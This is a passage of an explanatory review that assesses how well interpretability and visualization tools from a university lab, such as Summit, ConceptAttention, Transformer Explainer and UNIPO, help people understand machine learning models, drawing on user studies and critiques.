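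Hohman and colleagues also noticed that participants were quick to find reasons for whatever an explanation showed, without first asking whether it was correct. An earlier study they cite found similar behavior in a fraud-detection team. Different methods gave the team widely varying explanations, and the experts, unaware of the disagreement, were eager to trust any of them. The Gamut study could not measure how often this eagerness leads to a bad decision, because its questions were about what each model did and its charts contained no deliberate errors.

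For their 2020 study *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues planted errors. Harmanpreet Kaur was at the University of Michigan, and her five co-authors were at Microsoft Research. Three of the five, including Rich Caruana, later helped build GAM Changer, so some of the strongest evidence that people misread these charts comes from the lab's own collaborators.

The researchers first interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work, then built six such problems into an exercise with census data. The exercise used a model that predicted whether someone had earned more than $50,000 in 1994. For one problem, the team replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age, as a careless analyst might do with missing values. As a result, the model's predicted chance of high income spiked at age 38.

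Eleven data scientists explored the model. Six had GAM charts and five had charts from SHAP, a method that divides the credit for each prediction among the input features. Four spotted the problem with age. Only one noticed that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt." were the same category under three names. On average they found 2.5 of the six problems, yet rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant said of the spike at 38, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it".

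The team then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. The team asked respondents what the score on each chart's axis represented.

| What the chart explained | Accurate answer | Partly accurate | Repeated the axis title | Did not understand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prediction | 5.6% | 16.4% | 23.4% | 54.6% |
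| One feature | 1.9% | 7.5% | 43.0% | 47.6% |
| The whole model | 1.9% | 1.9% | 48.2% | 48.0% |

The false charts made people less confident that the model was reasonable, especially GAM users. But few people voiced any suspicion, and those who saw the false charts rated the model about as ready for use as the others did. Across the survey, only 18% rated its readiness low and 14% were neutral. People with more machine learning experience read the charts more accurately and were more reluctant to deploy the model.

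The figures for the axes probably exaggerate the confusion. Plenty of people can use a chart without being able to define its units, and Kaur and colleagues acknowledge that they found it hard to separate a rough understanding from a deep one. The planted errors are better evidence, because missing them has consequences whether or not a person can explain the axis. People also read GAMs more accurately and with less effort than SHAP, which supports the lab's choice of GAMs for Gamut and GAM Changer.

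This does not refute Gamut, which Kaur and colleagues cite as evidence that interactivity helps people understand a model. Their survey used static charts, and neither study tested whether an interactive display would have helped more people catch the false ages. Training may also help. In *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021), most of the ten practitioners used a different explanation tool successfully, although they struggled with some background concepts, and the paper stresses the value of good tutorials. Kaur's participants also had tutorials, but many seem to have learned little from them.

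Misreading a visual explanation matters more when the tool lets people act on what they see. Someone who misunderstands a curve in Gamut has a mistaken belief, but in GAM Changer they can also edit the model based on it.

### ConceptAttention: where is the dragon?

The lab has continued to make saliency maps. *ConceptAttention* (Helbling, Meral and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method for text-to-image programs such as Flux. The user types a word such as "dragon" and gets a map of where the dragon is in the image.

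Flux divides an image into patches and represents each patch, and each piece of the prompt, as a vector (a list of numbers). Its attention layers update each vector using information from the others. ConceptAttention adds a vector for each word the user wants to find, and processes it with the weights Flux already uses for the prompt. The concept vectors are updated using information from the image and one another, but they aren't used to update the image or prompt vectors, so adding them doesn't change the finished image.

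The program then compares each patch with each concept. If oₓ is the attention layer's output for patch x and o_c is its output for concept c, the patch's score for that concept is

exp(oₓ · o_c) / Σ exp(oₓ · oₖ), summed over all the concepts k.

The dot product oₓ · o_c is larger when the vectors point in similar directions. Suppose a patch has dot products of 2 with "dragon", 0 with "sky" and 0 with "rock". Its scores are about 79%, 11% and 11%. The final map is an average over several layers. Because a patch's scores always add up to 100%, its score for "dragon" depends partly on which other words the user lists.

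Helbling and colleagues tested the maps on 4,276 photographs in which people had already marked the main object. They added noise to each photograph, ran it through Flux, and gave ConceptAttention the object's name along with background words such as "grass" and "sky". They kept the patches that scored above average and compared them with the marked region. Their main measure is the area covered by both the map and the marked region, divided by the area covered by either. If each covers 100 patches and they share 80, the score is 80/120, or 67%.

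ConceptAttention averaged 71.0%. The best rival method, which used a different kind of model, scored 69.4%, and the attention maps researchers usually take from image generators scored 59.9% on Flux. The lead was larger on photographs containing several kinds of object, where ConceptAttention scored 51.4% and the next best method scored 38.1%. That result is good evidence that ConceptAttention's maps draw on something Flux has learned, since an edge detector could not tell a dog from a sofa.

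The score does not prove that a map shows the cause of an output. The marked regions show where people see a dog, and a method can find the dog without showing what the model relied on. Guided Backpropagation also outlined objects well. The concept vectors cannot affect the image, so at most they show that certain patches contain information about a concept. Flux may or may not use that information to generate the image. Chau describes the tool on his homepage as visualizing concepts "in generated images", but the scored tests used existing photographs, not images Flux had generated.

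Testing whether the "dragon" component causes the dragon to appear would require interfering with the model. A researcher could remove that component from the highlighted patches while Flux generates the image and see whether the dragon disappears. A randomization test would be a smaller step. Helbling and colleagues' experiments include neither test, and instead compare layers, noise levels and versions of the method to find which locates objects best. They present the maps as showing how a model "sees" an image, which the evidence broadly supports. They also hope the method will help people understand a model's biases, and for that purpose it matters a great deal whether the model uses what the map shows.

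### What the lab and its critics have said

Chau's lab addressed the danger of misleading explanations directly in *Interpretation Meets Safety* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2025), a survey of nearly 70 works that use interpretation to make large language models safer. All six authors were at Georgia Tech, and Chau was listed last.

The survey finds limits in almost every family of methods. Deleting words to see which ones matter can produce unnatural text, so the resulting explanations may not reflect how the model normally works. Many units respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes it risky to give each a single name. Classifiers that look for a concept in a model's activations often fail on new tasks, and a model's own account of its reasoning can be unreliable. The survey warns that misleading interpretations can lead to "overtrust and unsafe decisions" and calls for standard tests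 of whether an explanation is faithful to the model.

The warning also applies to the lab's own work. Lee and colleagues call their LLM Attributor a prominent tool for tracing false statements to the training data. In the same survey, they explain that similarity between an output and a training example does not establish a cause, and that researchers dispute how well some of the more rigorous methods work on LLMs. They also admit that they did not compare methods quantitatively, so readers might rely too much on some of them or "mistakenly assume that interpretation guarantees safety". They are franker than most tool-builders, but their advice is to the field, and they did not run new tests of the lab's earlier tools.

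Little published criticism names any of those tools. The clearest example is *PatchLens*, by Lincroft, Chan and colleagues at Northeastern University (2026), which compares their own teaching tool with the lab's Transformer Explainer. The paper objects that tools like Transformer Explainer teach what a language model is built from, but not how it arrived at a particular prediction. PatchLens lets a learner copy an activation from one prompt into another and see whether the answer changes, for instance from Rome to Paris. ConceptAttention includes no small causal experiment of this kind.

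The complaint is that Transformer Explainer leaves something out, not that it misleads anyone. A study of 61 non-experts did not establish whether people knew more after using the new tool, PatchLens, than after using Transformer Explainer. However, 21 of the 32 people using PatchLens wrote their own prompts, compared with 1 of the 29 using Transformer Explainer.

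## Do visual explanations hold up for large models and many users?

A user can correctly read an accurate picture of one unit and still learn very little about a network with hundreds of thousands of units. A model may also be too large to run or display in the user's browser, and a tool that helped three engineers may not help three hundred others. These problems need separate solutions, because a better summary of the units won't make a model fit in a browser, and solving both problems would still leave a tool that was tested on too few people.

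### Too many units to look at

The lab's best-known attempt to reduce the number of pictures is Summit, which draws one graph for each label, such as "tench", a yellow-brown fish. Hohman, Park and colleagues (2019) applied it to the classifier Inception-V1 and the 1.2 million photographs of ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 labels.

Summit first counts how often each unit is among the most active in its layer. In a network of this type, a unit applies one small filter at every position in the photograph, which gives a grid of activations, and Summit keeps the largest. For example, if three photographs of tench pass through a layer with four units, Summit might record the two most active units for each photograph.

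| | Hand unit | Scales unit | Water unit | Wheel unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph 1 | 9 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Photograph 2 | 7 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Photograph 3 | 8 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Times in the top two | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The hand unit comes out as the most typical of tench. Summit's actual rule takes a varying number of units from each photograph, rather than always the top two. It converts the photograph's activations into shares of their total, then counts units from the strongest down until their shares add up to about 3%. A photograph that activates one unit very strongly therefore adds fewer units to the count than one that activates many units about equally.

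The counts don't show how units in different layers work together. Suppose a unit in the next layer responds to hands holding fish, and its weights for the four units described above are 0.2, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. In the first photograph, the hand unit contributes 9 × 0.2 = 1.8 to the new unit's activation, and the scales unit contributes 6 × 0.9 = 5.4. Over the three photographs, the scales unit is among the top two contributors three times, the hand unit twice and the water unit once. The scales unit therefore has the strongest link to the new unit, even though the hand unit was more active. In the real network each contribution is a grid, so Summit again takes the largest value. It records the top five contributors to each unit.

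The program then treats the whole network as a graph, with units as points and the counts as weights. It runs Personalized PageRank, which is related to Google's method for ranking web pages. This gives higher scores to units that are often active for the label and have strong links to other important units. The program shows the top few units in each layer as feature visualizations joined by lines. Preparing the graphs for all 1,000 labels took less than a day on a machine with eight graphics processors.

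In the early layers of the tench graph, the team found detectors for fingers, hands and people, but fish detectors first appeared in a middle layer. They saw that most of the tench photographs showed a person holding the fish. They then suspected that the graph for lionfish, whose venomous spines discourage people from picking them up, would have no people detectors, and it had none. A successful prediction like this is better evidence than a plausible picture. It doesn't prove that the classifier depends on the hands, because Hohman and colleagues didn't switch off the hand detectors and check whether the label changed.

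Counting can also make the wrong units look important. The team found five units that were highly active whatever the photograph showed, including one that responded to the edge of the image. These appeared as important features of many labels until the team excluded them and recalculated every graph. Units with a subtler fault would be harder to catch, because Summit cannot automatically measure whether a unit detects anything meaningful.

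A user of Summit may also find several units that respond to much the same thing. Haekyu Park and others in the lab published NeuroCartography, which groups such units, in 2021. *ConceptExplainer* (2022), a paper on another tool, says that NeuroCartography groups units in the same layer when the same images activate them, and treats those images as the concept. For example, three units in a layer that respond to the same photographs of dogs' faces would form one group. Each concept belongs to a single layer, so an expert can follow how concepts change from one layer to the next.

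Grouping shortens the list, but someone still has to look at the images and work out what the units respond to. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested how well people can do this, using 767 units from nine image networks. The oldest was GoogLeNet, another name for Summit's Inception-V1, which has 6.8 million parameters (the numbers a network learns in training). The largest had 89 million. Some networks learned from about a million images and others from 400 million.

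Online workers saw nine images that strongly excited a unit and nine that barely did, then chose which of two new photographs excited it more. Thirty people judged each unit. Guessing would give 50%. With real photographs as examples, people scored about 80% on all nine networks. Feature visualizations helped less on every network where the team tried them. People scored slightly lower on the newest designs than on GoogLeNet, although most differences between networks were not statistically significant. A larger network therefore has more units to understand, and each one is no easier to understand.

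Even the 80% score came from an easy test, because the two test photographs were the ones that activated the unit most and least in the entire collection. For two of the networks, the team also tried slightly less extreme photographs, from the 99th percentile of a unit's activations. Scores fell sharply when the examples were real photographs, and almost to chance when they were feature visualizations. This fits the argument by Geirhos and colleagues that one can learn little about the rest of a unit's behaviour from its peak activation.

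Zimmermann and colleagues collected more than 130,000 answers, of which 76,000 passed all the quality checks. They estimate that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000, so they released the answers to help others develop automatic measures. The networks they tested are small by current standards. They also assumed each feature has its own unit, but acknowledged that a network might spread a feature across many.

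Much of the recent work on language models starts from that possibility. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that translates one layer's activations, x, into a longer list, z, and then tries to rebuild the original from it:

z = f(Wₑx + bₑ) and x̂ = W_d z + b_d.

The W's and b's are numbers learned in training, and f typically replaces negative values with zero. Training pushes x̂ towards x while keeping most of z at zero, in the hope that each entry in z, called a feature, will stand for a single concept. Features may be clearer than activations, but there are many more of them. In Google's Gemma-2-2b, the autoencoders turn 2,304 activations in each layer into 16,384 features, or about 426,000 features across 26 layers.

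*ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) lets users search a model's features. A user types a word such as "plant", and the program finds the layers and features whose written descriptions match it best. A map groups features with similar descriptions. The user can then enter a sentence to see which words activate a feature, or turn the feature up or down while the model writes. Turning it up or down tests the feature's causal effect on the text, a kind of test that Summit lacks. In one example, turning up a plant feature filled a passage about a garden with botanical words, and turning it down shifted the passage towards the environment and the narrator's feelings.

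The search depends on the descriptions, which another language model wrote after reading the texts that activate each feature most. If a description is wrong, the user may never find the feature. A chart in ConceptViz helps users spot wrong descriptions by picking out texts that activate a feature strongly but don't fit its description. For the plant feature, one of these texts used "plant" to mean a factory.

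Twelve students with experience of language-model research tried ConceptViz and rated each of its main displays above 4 out of 5 on average, though they had no other tool to compare it with. The display still ran smoothly with a million features, but Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, argue that searching for known concepts and browsing features one at a time make it hard for users to discover anything unexpected. Their tool arranges features in nested clusters, so users can start with a broad topic and zoom in.

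### Models too large to display

For beginners, Chau's lab took the opposite approach: it chose a small language model and showed how all its main parts fit together. In *Transformer Explainer*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2024) describe a web page that runs GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019. They presented the tool at CHI 2026, a leading conference on human-computer interaction.

The visitor types the beginning of a sentence, and the page shows how GPT-2 predicts what comes next. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a vector. The vectors then pass through a series of blocks. In each block, an attention step compares a token's "query" with the "key" of each token before it. The better the match, the more of that earlier token's "value" it adds. Coloured bands trace the vectors through the model, and clicking on a step shows the arithmetic.

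At the end, GPT-2 gives every possible next token a score, sᵢ, and converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ/T) / Σ exp(sⱼ/T).

T is the temperature, which people often describe as a creativity setting. If only two tokens are possible, with scores of 2 and 1, their probabilities are 73% and 27% at a temperature of 1. They become 88% and 12% at 0.5, and 62% and 38% at 2. Visitors can move a slider to see how temperature changes the probabilities for their own sentence.

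Cho and colleagues chose GPT-2 because it is well known, fast and similar in structure to more advanced models. It is also small enough to run on the visitor's own computer, but too large to show in full on one screen. The smallest version has 12 blocks, each with 12 attention units called heads, and the page shows one head in one block at a time. A much larger model would be difficult to run in a browser, and a long prompt would soon clutter the display.

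To test whether people learned anything, the team randomly assigned 90 adults who knew little about generative AI to use Transformer Explainer, read a popular blog post or watch a series of videos. Participants had up to 45 minutes to study, then took a closed-book quiz of seven questions. The tool's users answered 73.3% correctly on average, significantly more than either of the other groups. The video group felt they understood the subject about as well as the tool's users did but scored lower, which is a good reason to distrust studies that only ask people how much they learned.

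The tool's users did better than the video group on the model's overall structure and better than the blog group on how it chooses the next token. Their advantage on attention was borderline. They did comparatively poorly on the multi-layer perceptron, a part of each block. It was the only quiz topic without its own interactive display, which suggests that the interaction helped users learn the other topics.

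Cho and colleagues excluded 38 of the original 128 participants, mostly based on how they had used their assigned material, which could distort the comparison if one group lost more weak students than another. They also used one-sided tests, which can detect only an advantage for their tool, although doubling the main p-value of 0.021 would still leave it below the usual threshold of 0.05. Participants took the quiz straight after the lesson, so it didn't measure what they remembered later. The study is still much better evidence of learning than the lab had for GAN Lab.

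More than 490,000 people in over 200 countries had used Transformer Explainer by the time of the CHI paper, but the evidence that it improves understanding comes from the 90 participants in the study.

A learner can apply the general scheme to other models of this type, which also split text into tokens, use attention to combine information and choose the next token from a list of probabilities. The details transfer less well, and if one head in GPT-2 links pronouns to names, there is no reason to expect the corresponding head in a larger model to do the same. Studying GPT-2 also cannot show how a chatbot learned to follow instructions or solve maths problems, because GPT-2 was trained only to continue text.

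The lab's newer tool UNIPO covers some of that later training. In reinforcement-learning fine-tuning, a model writes answers, receives a score for each and becomes more likely to write answers like those that scored well. Cho, Greenhalgh and colleagues (2026), in *UNIPO*, explain five algorithms for doing this. One of them, GRPO, has the model answer the same question several times and compares the scores. An answer with score r gets an advantage of

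A = (r − the group's average score) / the group's standard deviation.

If two answers score 1 and two score 0, the average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the good answers have an advantage of +1 and the bad ones −1. UNIPO colours tokens green if the next update will make them more likely and pink if it will make them less likely.

In one example, the model has to find the larger of two numbers with a sum of 31 and a difference of 3. Every answer in the group is 17, which is correct and receives the full score of 1. The tokens are white, though a student might expect them to be bright green. Since all the scores equal the average, each advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Seeing this surprising consequence of the formula in a real training run probably makes it easier to remember.

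UNIPO avoids running a large model in a browser by displaying records of past training. It loads only the step that the user opens. The supplied records come from a model with about a billion parameters. Cho and colleagues expect the displays to work for other models but have yet to confirm it. But learners can't change the training and see what happens, as they can in GAN Lab.

The paper has no user study. It describes how an imaginary Professor Quinn might teach a class with the maths example, and how an imaginary researcher called Riley might compare two algorithms before an expensive training run. Riley comes up with a hybrid of the two, but the story ends before she tests it.

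### Tests on too few people

Papers in this field often feature imaginary users. *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?* (Subramonyam and Hullman, 2023) examined 52 papers on interactive visualizations for machine learning, including five from Chau's lab: ActiVis, GAN Lab, Summit, CNN Explainer and NeuroCartography.

All 52 papers supported their tool with a case study, in which an expert, an author or an invented user explores a model and finds something. Only 15 described an expert acting on the finding, such as by changing the training data. Nineteen reported how a change affected the model or its training, and eight measured how well users performed. In three papers, the authors were also the experts consulted about the design.

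One successful case shows that a tool can help, but to show that it usually helps, researchers need many more cases and a comparison with what people would have done without it. Subramonyam and Hullman found that papers often claimed a tool was generally helpful when they had only shown that it could help. Several teams also had the same few experts help design a tool and then judge it. Many used familiar datasets, which makes it easy to build a tool that shows people what they already know.

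Summit's graphs for black bears and brown bears suggest that the network tells them apart by colour, which is reassuring but unsurprising. The tench graph was more useful, because it included hands, which surprised the team that built Summit and led them to a peculiarity in the photographs. However, both examples came from that team. They had shown Summit to researchers in industry and government and planned long-term studies, but their paper reports no test with users.

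The criticism fits ActiVis and Summit best, because both were meant for people who build models. It is less fair to GAN Lab and CNN Explainer, which are for teaching and shouldn't be judged by whether they improve a model. The survey's figures are approximate. Subramonyam and Hullman read five papers together to develop their categories, then divided the 52 between them, so most of the final judgments each depend on one reader. They selected the 52 from 76 suitable papers and did not claim to cover the whole field.

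Chau had already raised similar concerns in a 2021 survey of evaluation methods that he wrote with Fabian Sperrle and others. The survey, which Subramonyam and Hullman build on, found missing details in published evaluations and unstated assumptions about what users know.

The lab's recent work follows this advice unevenly. Before the quiz study of Transformer Explainer, Cho and colleagues had 145 people compare an earlier version with a blog post. Although 74% preferred the tool, some didn't know where to look first, so the team added a step-by-step guide. Participants in the later study rated the guide the most helpful feature. UNIPO, which Cho also led, came out in the same year as the CHI paper, but its evaluation had no real participants.
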